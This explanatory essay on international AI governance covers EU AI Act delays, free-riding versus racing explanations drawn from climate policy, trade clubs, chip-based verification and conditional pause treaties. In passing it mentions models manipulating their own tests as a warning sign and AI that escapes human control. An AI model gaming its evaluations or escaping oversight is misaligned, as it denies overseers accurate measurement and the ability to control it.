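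Even on identifying people in a crowd, the disagreement between European and Chinese law is partly one of degree. Both allow it for reasons of public security, but they differ over how serious the threat must be and whether anyone outside the police has to approve.

### Copied language, weak enforcement and cheap promises

Governments can write the same words for different reasons. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland, which published the earliest strategies, shaped the language that later governments adopted, and that African governments with few AI specialists relied heavily on the African Union's strategy. If nine governments copied a paragraph on ethics from a tenth, a count would show ten endorsements, but only the tenth government would have worked out what it wanted. The other nine may just have had no objection.

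Faveri and Bhasin didn't trace who copied from whom, so the extent of copying is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the wording of strategies and checking which came first. Copying matters less once a government enforces a copied rule, because the government then bears the rule's consequences wherever the wording came from.

Far more governments have written an AI strategy than a binding AI law. Fattahi estimates that over 70 countries have strategies but only about 27 have binding laws specific to AI. The figure of 27 is too low if it counts EU members separately, because the AI Act alone binds 27 countries, and China and South Korea also have AI laws. Countries without an AI law may rely on general privacy or discrimination laws, which a count of AI-specific laws would miss.

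A country may pass a law and not enforce it. China's labelling rules had been in force for more than five months before the February 2026 campaign. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls that campaign the first major enforcement action that regulators had disclosed. Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret, since the removal of 543,000 items could mean that regulators are strict, that many people ignore the rules, or both.

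Newer counts are faster to produce. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Mapping* uses language models to sort laws and other documents, collected as of March 2026, by the risks they cover. Like earlier counts, it can show that a government has written about a risk, but not that this has made anyone safer.

A costly rule is better evidence of a government's preferences than a stated principle, but the cost to a country depends partly on how many AI companies it has. The EU's labelling rules also apply to foreign companies, so American and Chinese businesses bear some of the expense. The United States would bear more of the cost if it adopted the same rules, so its refusal would not show that Americans care less about deepfakes.

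## Do governments behave like free-riders?

The EU passed the AI Act without waiting for the United States or China to pass similar laws, which does not look like free-riding. Political scientists have debated the same puzzle in climate policy, where governments have a longer record. Their dispute shows how hard it is to tell from governments' actions whether they are free-riding.

### The dispute over climate policy

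Researchers usually model climate change as a free-riding problem, in which each country would rather leave emissions cuts to the others. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, compared this model with policy data, archives and interviews. If free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would act only when others did, give up if a major country dropped out, and want a treaty with monitoring and penalties before committing themselves. Instead, many governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without a treaty to limit free-riding.

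Aklin and Mildenberger think distributive conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free-riding does. A carbon tax hurts coal companies and helps solar companies, so policy depends on which side has more influence. But they also found that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. A government with a large coal industry might reject a carbon tax because it wants other countries to bear the cost of cutting emissions, or because coal companies have more influence over it.

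Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that standard models of free-riding do not predict that countries will reciprocate, or that they will do nothing without a treaty, so the tests are weak evidence of whether the models are right. In the ten-country game, for example, a country that gets back 0.3 of each 1 it spends has no reason to reciprocate, and one that gets back 1.2 spends even without a treaty. Both would fail the tests even though they behave as the free-riding model predicts.

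Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their conclusion in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, but their objection also weakens the case for free-riding. If the model allows governments to act or not act, with or without a treaty, a government's failure to act doesn't show that it is free-riding.

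### Do countries do less when others do more?

In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) tested the more specific prediction that free-riders do less when others do more, because each further cut in emissions then makes less difference. The relaxed country in the three-country example did this when it reduced its effort from 1 to 0.6.

Climate laws from 199 countries and the EU between 1990 and 2024 show the opposite of free-riding. When other countries passed 10% more climate laws in one year, a country was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to pass one the next year, even after allowing for its own long-term trend. Melnick found a similar pattern in the strictness of environmental policies in two smaller groups of countries.

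Melnick also looked at the American elections of 2016 and 2020. Free-riders should have done more after Donald Trump's victory, to make up for the United States doing less, and less after Joe Biden's. After Trump won, a country's probability of passing a climate law in a given month fell by 2 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. After Biden won, it rose by 7 points, compared with an average of about 12%. The Biden estimate uses laws passed up to four years before and after the election, so other events, such as the recovery from the pandemic, may explain part of the rise, although it remained when Melnick allowed for trends.

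The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Melnick counts the rise after Biden's victory as evidence against free-riding, because free-riders should have done less. The same rise would count as evidence for free-riding under the first of Aklin and Mildenberger's tests, because countries acted once they expected a major country to act. Saying that a government is or isn't free-riding therefore means little without also saying what a free-rider would have done.

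Melnick suggests that governments learn from each other. One country's effort makes the next country's effort less necessary, but it is also evidence that green policies are good for the economy. In Melnick's illustrative example, the first country raises its effort from 0.33 to 1.33. A second country that learned nothing from this would cut its own effort by 1, but one that is already optimistic and takes the first country's effort as good news raises its own from 1.44 to 2.67. A pessimistic country may still free-ride.

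Governments could learn from each other's AI laws in the same way. If a government sees companies comply with the EU's rules at modest cost, it may copy them. If it sees the EU postpone the rules, it may conclude that they are harder to apply than they look.

Even if countries tighten their policies together, they may not be doing enough. Melnick separates how countries respond to each other from whether they all do too little. If ten countries each raised their effort from 1% to 2% of what would be best for the group, nearly all the work would still be undone.

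Voters don't seem to insist on reciprocity either. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. A foreign government's unconditional pledge to act increased support for ambitious climate policy, but a pledge to act if others did had no such effect. Other countries' behaviour therefore affects public opinion, but these voters were not simply waiting for a deal before supporting action.

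### What would a free-rider want other countries to do?

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, offer another way to recognise free-riding. A free-rider would want other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia has tried to stop anyone from doing so, because those cuts would reduce the value of its oil. It has worked hard to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

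Some scholars see climate politics as a struggle between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. Each side tries to protect what it owns, and wealthier owners have more influence. Policies in turn affect who is wealthy. A country that delays climate policy protects oil companies' profits, which they can spend on opposing the next policy. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

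AI companies are like oil companies in that strict rules could reduce the value of their assets, such as models and data centres. A government that waits to regulate until the industry has grown may therefore find it harder to do so. The comparison is limited because most AI rules would make a company's product more expensive to sell, but not worthless.

Each explanation for a weak or missing AI rule suggests something different about the rest of a government's behaviour.

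| Explanation | When other countries tighten their rules | Which rules it most wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | It welcomes their effort and does no more itself | Rules that mostly protect people abroad |
| Race | It becomes more willing to tighten its own, if they are rivals | Rules that slow its leading developers |
| Difference in preferences | It carries on as before | Rules that its people dislike |
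| Lobbying | It objects if their rules hurt its companies | Rules that cost influential companies most |
| Unready technical standards | It borrows their standards if it can | Rules that companies cannot yet show they meet |

These are tendencies, and a government may have several motives at once. Looking for these tendencies is still more useful than asking only whether a government acted before others did.

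### Why did the EU delay its own rules?

The EU had good reasons to pass the AI Act without waiting for other countries. Its treaties allow it to pass laws that improve its single market, and it used that power for the Act. A single law protects people in all 27 member countries and spares companies from following 27 different laws. The EU gets these benefits whatever China and the United States do, much like the country in the free-riding game that gets back more than it contributes. Its decision to go first is therefore weak evidence that governments do not free-ride.

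The EU's decision to delay parts of the AI Act is more revealing. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, the EU moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

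The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the new dates for its AI rules to late preparation. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready, and national governments had been slow to set up their authorities and systems for checking compliance. This made the rules a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason. Its members approved the new dates by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

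Free-riding explains little of the EU's choice of which AI rules to postpone. A free-rider would have weakened the rules that mostly protect people in other countries. The EU instead postponed rules on hiring and credit, which mostly protect Europeans. It left in force its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and could harm people anywhere if misused. However, American companies make most of the leading general-purpose models, so these duties cost European industry relatively little. The EU may also have postponed the hiring and credit rules, which it classes as high-risk, because the standards for them were missing.

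The same amendment made the AI Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that sell other image generators must take reasonable steps to stop people from using them to make such material. The ban suggests that EU lawmakers had not simply lost interest in regulating AI.

Competition with other regions probably influenced the delay. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presents the changes as part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and warns that missing standards could raise costs and slow innovation. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces that programme partly to the Draghi report, which says that too much regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage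 against those in "other blocs". Losing competitiveness is a milder worry than losing a race to build superintelligence, but in both cases each region's best rules depend on how light its rivals' rules are.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses only €68 million to €204 million, or less than 50 cents for each person in the EU. It expected a larger saving, about €223 million, from no longer requiring companies to make sure that their staff understood AI. These estimates cover only administrative costs, and a company may lose far more if it cancels a product because it cannot work out what the law requires.

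### Did lobbying decide the outcome?

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the proposed delay necessary, and telecommunications companies wanted a longer one. Consumer groups, trade unions and human rights organisations objected to the proposal, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

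Niestadt's account of what each side wanted makes it possible to compare their requests with the final law.

| Issue | What different groups wanted | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028; telecommunications companies wanted a year after standards were ready; many campaigners wanted no delay | The fixed dates |
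| Extra time to add hidden marks to AI-generated content | The Commission proposed six months and CCIA Europe wanted twelve | Four months |
| Registering systems that developers consider not to be high-risk | The Commission wanted to drop this duty; consumer groups and doctors wanted to keep it | A simpler form of registration |
| Staff knowledge of AI | The Commission wanted to end companies' duty; consumer groups and doctors wanted to keep it | A weaker duty for companies |

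The industry got the delay it most wanted but lost on several details. Even the delay is weak evidence of its influence, because lawmakers might have adopted it anyway. The Commission's proposal already included the dates CCIA Europe wanted, as the latest dates on which the duties could begin, and national governments also preferred fixed dates.

Business was also divided. Several business groups asked for a later start, while small companies mostly preferred guidance and simpler compliance to changes in the law. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers, which the American members of CCIA Europe would presumably oppose. A model that treats "industry" as one player leaves out these conflicts, just as one that treats a country as one player leaves out the conflict between industry and consumers.

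The missing standards best explain why the EU needed some delay, but they don't fully explain its length. The Commission proposed that the duties for hiring and similar systems begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers chose the latest date for everyone, so companies won't have to comply early even if the standards are ready early. Lawmakers may simply have wanted to give companies a date they could plan for, but their choice also gave the industry the longest delay the Commission had offered.

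The Commission did not publish a full assessment of the alternatives, which makes its reasons harder to judge. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no real options to compare. This is hard to accept because the change leaves people without some legal protections for another 16 months, and there were alternatives, such as keeping the original date for the largest companies.

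Some free-riding may have taken place inside the EU. A company that has shown its product complies in one member country can usually sell it in all 27, so careful checks by one government protect people in the others. Each government therefore has some reason to leave the cost of checking to its neighbours, which might explain why several were slow to set up their authorities. A shortage of trained staff would explain the delays just as well. Researchers could compare countries with similar resources to see whether those that expected to do the most checking for others were the slowest.

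### Why didn't California and China wait?

California passed its AI Transparency Act without an equivalent federal law. If free-riding were the main influence on its decision, California would have been an unlikely place for such a law, because many leading AI companies are based there. The state bears much of the cost, while people everywhere can benefit when those companies mark their images as AI-generated. But California's nearly 40 million residents also want to recognise fakes, and the benefit to them may be large enough for the state to act alone. The EU's marking rules begin on the same date as California's, so many companies would have to build the necessary tools anyway.

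The federal government's response to California's law doesn't look like free-riding. If it only wanted others to bear the cost of regulation, it should have welcomed the law. Instead, it is trying to override state AI laws, as Fattahi reported. Lobbying could explain this, as could a fear that state laws will slow American companies in a race with China.

A more sympathetic explanation is that Washington wants to spare companies from following 50 different laws. The EU used much the same argument to justify the AI Act, but it replaced separate national rules with a demanding common law. The United States has not passed a national AI law to replace the state ones, so for now overriding them mostly means having fewer rules.

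China regulated generative AI in 2023, before the EU had passed the AI Act. Its government would want controls on political content whatever rules other countries had. From its point of view, most of the benefit stays in China, so it had little reason to wait for others. China's early regulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a standard that mainly protected other countries.

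The Chinese government has also relaxed rules that made business difficult. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes China's controls on sending data abroad, which matter for AI because developers want large and varied datasets. In 2022 China began reviewing certain transfers for security. A year later it added restrictions on "important" data without clearly defining the term. European officials complained that the confusion could lead companies to invest less. In March 2024 China exempted data from activities such as international trade, provided that it contained no personal or "important" information. Some foreign companies said they still didn't know what "important" meant.

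China and the EU both introduced rules without an international agreement, then softened them when they proved hard to follow. Neither waited for a rival to defect before doing so. The cost of compliance seems to explain the timing better than free-riding does, although pressure to remain competitive may have made both governments more willing to listen to businesses.

China also regulates AI while trying to lead in it. Aaronson describes the government's 2017 plan to develop AI, which it has supported with subsidies, research funding and investment funds. A government can therefore set strict rules on what chatbots may say while racing to build the most capable one. It may be willing to regulate as long as the rules don't slow the work it considers most important.

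### Does the American argument describe free-riding or a race?

Trump treats AI development as a race when he argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. A free-rider would be counting on China to keep Americans safe, and Trump doesn't claim that it will.

American behaviour supports this interpretation. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and, Aaronson notes, to capital and personal data. Chip restrictions cost American companies sales. A government would have reason to accept this loss if it wanted to stay ahead, but not if it were only trying to avoid expense. Aaronson suggests these measures could count as beggar-thy-neighbour policies. China accuses the United States of trying to build a "monopoly" over the AI industry.

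The restrictions also suggest that chipmakers' lobbying does not determine American policy. Trump has consulted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ABC News. Nvidia would benefit from light regulation of AI and from selling more of its best chips to China, but the government has granted it light regulation more fully than freedom to sell those chips.

The race with China may not justify all of Washington's opposition to AI rules. If the danger is that China will build more capable AI, the argument applies most clearly to rules that would slow the leading American developers, such as a requirement to hold back a model until it passes a safety test. It applies less clearly to rules against biased hiring software. Supporters could reply that many small rules add up to a large burden, but a broad campaign against state AI laws suggests that dislike of regulation or pressure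 from companies also plays a part. The campaign probably doesn't reflect what most voters want, as Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey clearly preferred safety to innovation.

Trump also says that the United States is already ahead of China "and all others". If the lead is large, the country can give up some of it for safety, as the leading state does in one outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model. His argument is stronger if the lead is small. Chinese models have made major advances and many American companies now use them, which is evidence that the lead has narrowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded in September 2026 by calling for more open American models. This is consistent with a race for customers, but releasing powerful open models without strong safeguards could make the world less safe.

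People who accept that there is a race can still disagree about regulation. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports the chip restrictions but wants AI development to slow down. China's state-run *Global Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". A plan that an American considers careful may therefore look to China like another way for the US to win.

### Do strict rules spread to other countries?

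A government may be willing to act first because it expects its rules to spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". If the EU is too large a market to abandon, foreign companies follow those rules, and some find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, since many of their companies already comply.

Suppose a company earns €100 million a year in the EU, and a new rule would cost it €20 million there. It stays because leaving would cost more. Following the rule in the rest of the world would cost another €10 million, while keeping a separate European version would cost €15 million, so the company follows the rule everywhere. If a separate version cost only €5 million, the company would keep one, and the rule would not protect people outside Europe. If the company earned only €15 million in the EU, it would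 leave.

Rules about how developers train a model should therefore spread more easily than rules about how people use it, because training a second model for Europe can cost far more than showing a warning only to European users. Similarly, the EU's requirement for hidden marks should spread more easily than its limits on police use of facial recognition. A company may find it simplest to mark every image, whereas a camera maker can sell the same camera under different conditions in each country.

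Privacy law provides some evidence that European rules spread. In 2023 India adopted a data protection law that, Aaronson writes, built on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, which gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt similar rules. But by 2024 the EU had approved only 15 countries. India's law also differs from the EU's on data transfers, which it allows by default except to countries on a government list, so the two laws do not amount to a common standard.

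The evidence for AI is weaker. California and South Korea might have followed the EU in adopting labelling rules, but the rules differ widely in their details. Governments may also be learning from each other, as in Melnick's model, or responding to the same technology at the same time. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether countries whose companies sell more to the EU copy its rules sooner.

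A strong Brussels effect would also make free-riding easier. A country with no AI rules of its own could still get safer AI because companies had changed their products to satisfy Europe. Its government might be avoiding the cost of duplicating European rules, even if it looked reckless or uninterested.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Governments could also compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules, but so far they seem to compete more with money. Aaronson reports that the EU planned to invest €200 billion in AI and Saudi Arabia planned to invest $40 billion. The highest estimate of what companies would save from the EU's new timetable is about 0.1% of the planned EU investment. A company choosing where to expand would probably care more about funding, computing power and skilled workers than about the savings from that delay.

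Some scholars argue that Europe's attempts to depend less on foreign technology, which go beyond AI regulation, have made it less competitive in industries that rely on data. Niestadt cites some researchers who fear that the AI Act's obligations will slow innovation and others who expect clear rules to increase public trust and give companies the confidence to use AI. The Commission originally estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company no more than €10,000, but later said that several of its cost estimates might be too low.

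The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody can yet observe whether they drive companies away. Companies may leave in anticipation, but they also have a reason to exaggerate how likely they are to leave while lawmakers are still negotiating. The delay will make the evidence harder to interpret, because a company that stays in Europe in 2027 may be staying because the rules are bearable or because they don't apply yet.

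A product may also be absent from a country for reasons other than strict local rules. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China, and both consider protecting the United States' lead in AI a matter of national security. A count of the products missing from a market would therefore overstate the effect of local regulation.

The EU has reduced one risk of acting alone by applying the AI Act to foreign companies that serve Europeans. An American company cannot undercut a European one in France by ignoring the Act. It may still have an advantage in Brazil, where the Act does not apply, but a European company could offer a less restricted version there too. A government with a large home market can therefore impose many rules on AI products without waiting for others. It has less protection when a rule restricts research, because a rival that ignores the rule can gain an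 advantage without selling anything in its market.

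## What kinds of agreement fit each cause of disagreement?

A government with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules. Several such governments together could also press other countries to adopt a common standard by trading freely only with those that do. This is a remedy for free-riding, but it does little about distrust between rivals or sincere disagreement over values, which call for other kinds of agreement.

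### Tariffs on outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) designed a club of this kind for carbon emissions. Each member would keep its price for emitting carbon dioxide at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax, a market in permits or both. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract many countries as long as the minimum carbon price is no more than $50 a tonne. Without a tariff, his model produces only small agreements, as Barrett's and Kolstad's do.

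The ten-country free-riding game shows how the tariff changes a country's choice. Suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.1, and ignore what they cost the members.

| Countries already in the club | Outsider joins | Outsider stays out, no tariffs | Outsider stays out, with tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Six | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Eight | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Nine | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

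Without tariffs on non-members, a country is always better off staying out of the club. With them, it would join a club of eight but not a club of six. A club therefore needs many members, or a few with very large markets, before its tariffs attract anyone else. Because groups that start small tend to stay small, Nordhaus would design the club to suit many countries from the start and then let each decide whether to join.

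### Certificates for countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply a similar idea to AI. Their plan has six steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and has a regulator enforce them. It might, for example, require a licence to train a model with more than a million billion billion (10²⁴) calculations, or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
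3. A new International AI Organization checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. It certifies countries, not companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After a transition period, a country may have to put these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

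A member that punishes an outsider loses some trade, so each member would rather leave the punishing to others. The last step addresses this second free-rider problem by taking away the certificate of any member that stops punishing outsiders.

Withholding chips from outsiders punishes them, as Nordhaus's tariff does, but also makes it harder for them to build a dangerous system. However, the AI restrictions would have little effect on a country that exports no AI products and needs few chips, while a tariff on all its exports would affect it. AI also has no equivalent of the carbon price, a single number that anyone can compare across countries, so the new organisation would have to judge whether each country's regulator does its job.

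### Has this worked in other fields?

Trager and colleagues borrowed much of their plan from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

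Rules against money laundering provide a more direct test of whether pressure changes national laws. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is fairly good evidence that governments change their rules under such pressure, but poor evidence that less laundering takes place, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

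They also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims and that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This only partly supports the plan, because a treaty that lowers tariffs gives its members something they already want. A safety treaty enforced with tariffs may not work as well.

Aviation is also an easier case than AI. An unsafe airline harms its own passengers first, so each country has its own reasons to follow the rules. Trager and colleagues point out that the most powerful countries had similar interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge.

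### Protectionism and the missing powers

A club could use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. World trade law lets countries restrict trade to protect life and health, unless the measure is a "disguised restriction on international trade". To tell the difference, a trade panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade the measure blocks, and whether a milder one is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls based on an international standard would probably pass this test if they reduced the risk, although it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

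A standard can pass this test and still favour the countries that wrote it, for instance by requiring evaluations that only their largest companies can afford. Trager and colleagues propose giving seats on the organisation's board to countries with and without advanced AI, which should reduce this bias. Limiting the certificate to risks that cross borders would help more, because a country could not then use it to exclude a rival over privacy or copyright.

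The club's other problem is that it needs the leading AI powers. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed. One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. A club without the United States would fail that condition, because its members would have to give up American AI and perhaps American chips. If the United States joined but China did not, Beijing would see the club as the existing chip restrictions under a new name.

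*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can choose to regulate at home. Trade penalties are therefore better suited to bringing in other countries once the United States and China have agreed than to making those two agree. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the standard by putting a dangerous project under military control.

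### When should rivals slow down?

Rivals in a race need some assurance that the others will comply with an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they can get it without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has consequences serious enough to deter it. She has worked on an arrangement of this kind as a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group.

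Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating on an agreement to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good, each of two equal states gets 0.50 if both pause. A state that secretly races gets 0.57 if undetected, but only 0.28 if its rival finds out at once and races too. On these figures, a state gains nothing by cheating once the chance of being found out reaches about 25%. The chance would have to be higher if discovery came late, after the cheat had built up a lead.

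Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a conditional pause on AI development. Companies and governments could train models above a certain amount of computing power as long as they passed regular audits. If government AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country responsible would have to pause development of that model. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

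A conditional treaty, which requires a pause only if danger appears, suits governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. A government that expects little danger should also expect the pause clause to seldom apply and so to be a small burden. If it still refuses to sign, it probably objects to something else, such as audits or the loss of control over its own industry.

But the governments have to agree on when the condition is met. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as immature, and Britain's AI safety institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A government with such a model could argue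 that nobody had proved it dangerous. Righetti suggests tests whose results would be hard to dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help.

The threshold is also unsettled. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to revise the threshold often, perhaps every couple of months.

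Wagman proposes that governments agree on warning signs in advance. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden jump in a developer's use of computing power. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. They would act earlier than under a rule that required proof of danger, but there would also be more false alarms, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could use any of them as an excuse.

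### How could rivals check on each other?

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training. American companies would probably object too. Checks that stay outside the model are therefore the most acceptable.

Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of checks by how feasible they are. The most feasible is using customs records and financial intelligence, which can show who is buying chips. Next are satellite images and infrared sensors, which can be used to find data centres, and then on-site inspections. Devices built into the chips are the least feasible for now. The easiest checks can show that a country has a large data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous model there.

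Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how an extra processor on each AI chip could fill that gap by verifying what the chip was doing or stopping it from breaking agreed rules. If two rival blocs didn't trust each other's processors, each could supply its own, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed.

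Inspectors would also take a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and test them thoroughly. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling might catch a country secretly building a large data centre, but a thief might need only one altered device to copy a powerful model. Older chips without the extra processor would remain in use, so governments would have to register them.

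Nuclear inspections offer some evidence that governments will share sensitive information if it is protected. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to consider intelligence from national governments. It limited which staff could see the material and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues cite Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who credit these precautions with persuading governments to share more. But governments also seem to have used the agency to learn nuclear secrets. To reduce that risk for AI, Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect the companies in their own countries, though rival governments may not believe what those regulators report.

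Incident notification is much easier to agree on, because a government can warn others about a failure without letting anyone inspect its models. The United States and China have agreed to open a channel for this. Scholefield and colleagues would also require companies to report harm caused by AI and give the public a way to report it, partly because people may support strict rules only after seeing concrete harm. Notification could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack, although it does not slow a race on its own.

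### A narrow core and national choice

Alesina and colleagues' model suggests that a common standard should cover as little as possible when countries want different things. Wagman reaches the same conclusion about the United States and China. She doesn't expect them to agree soon on privacy, surveillance or censorship, but neither gains from AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

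For other standards, countries could choose their own rules and, where possible, use mutual recognition, under which they accept each other's tests or certificates. Aviation already combines mutual recognition with common minimum standards, set by ICAO. By law, China recognises foreign certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the EU has a similar rule. A country can therefore be stricter than the minimum at home without making every foreign pilot qualify again.

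Without that minimum, mutual recognition would reward weak checks. Suppose France accepts any certificate from 20 other countries, and one of them approves every product after a quick look at the paperwork. Companies would get their certificates there, and France's own tests would protect almost nobody. The International Electrotechnical Commission guards against this by having testing bodies review one another. It also bars countries from repeating tests that another body has already done.

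AI safety institutes will probably need mutual recognition too. An institute may have the access and security clearance to examine only its own country's models, so institutes elsewhere would have to rely on its results. British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which shows that close allies can cooperate on testing but is weak evidence of whether the United States would accept a Chinese test.

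Several proposals from 2026 would make this easier by having countries use common tests. The Paris Call's signatories promised to work on a shared framework for evaluating models, and Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman thinks these evaluators could provide part of the technical basis for an international agreement, but could not reassure a rival government by themselves.

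Two governments could use the same test to measure a model's ability to help make a pathogen and still disagree about how much ability is too much. Because protection against pathogens depends on the laxest government, the common core of an agreement needs a shared limit as well as a shared test.

Mutual recognition also works better for facts than for values. Germany could accept a Korean laboratory's measurement of how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes, but it would still have to decide for itself whether German police may use the system on a crowd.

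### Who protects people from their own governments?

A narrow core could leave people without protection from their own governments. A treaty on pathogens and loss of control would protect dissidents from a worldwide catastrophe, but not from government surveillance. It could even make surveillance easier, because Scholefield and colleagues would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and report on their use, and a repressive government could use such records to find critics. Governments that had signed the treaty might also be less willing to criticise one another over human rights.

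A broader treaty might not protect her either. A government that relies on mass surveillance would probably refuse to sign a treaty that effectively banned the practice, and other countries would then also lose its cooperation on pathogens. The government might sign a ban without enforcement, like UNESCO's, but such a ban would not protect her.

It is probably best to keep the core treaty narrow and supplement it with other agreements. Countries that want stronger protections can adopt them together, as the parties to the Council of Europe's convention do, and can refuse to buy or sell surveillance tools. The core treaty should allow both, and should limit who can see the records it requires. Many people would still be unprotected from their own governments, but a broader core treaty could leave them unprotected from a catastrophe as well.

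### Paying for unequal costs

Some governments would accept a standard if it cost them less. In the ten-country game, a country that pays 1 for safety loses 0.7, while each of the other nine gains 0.3. If each of the nine gave that country 0.1, all ten would end up 0.2 better off. But each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay, so a fund for poorer countries can also have a free-rider problem. Making contributions a condition of club membership would reduce this problem.

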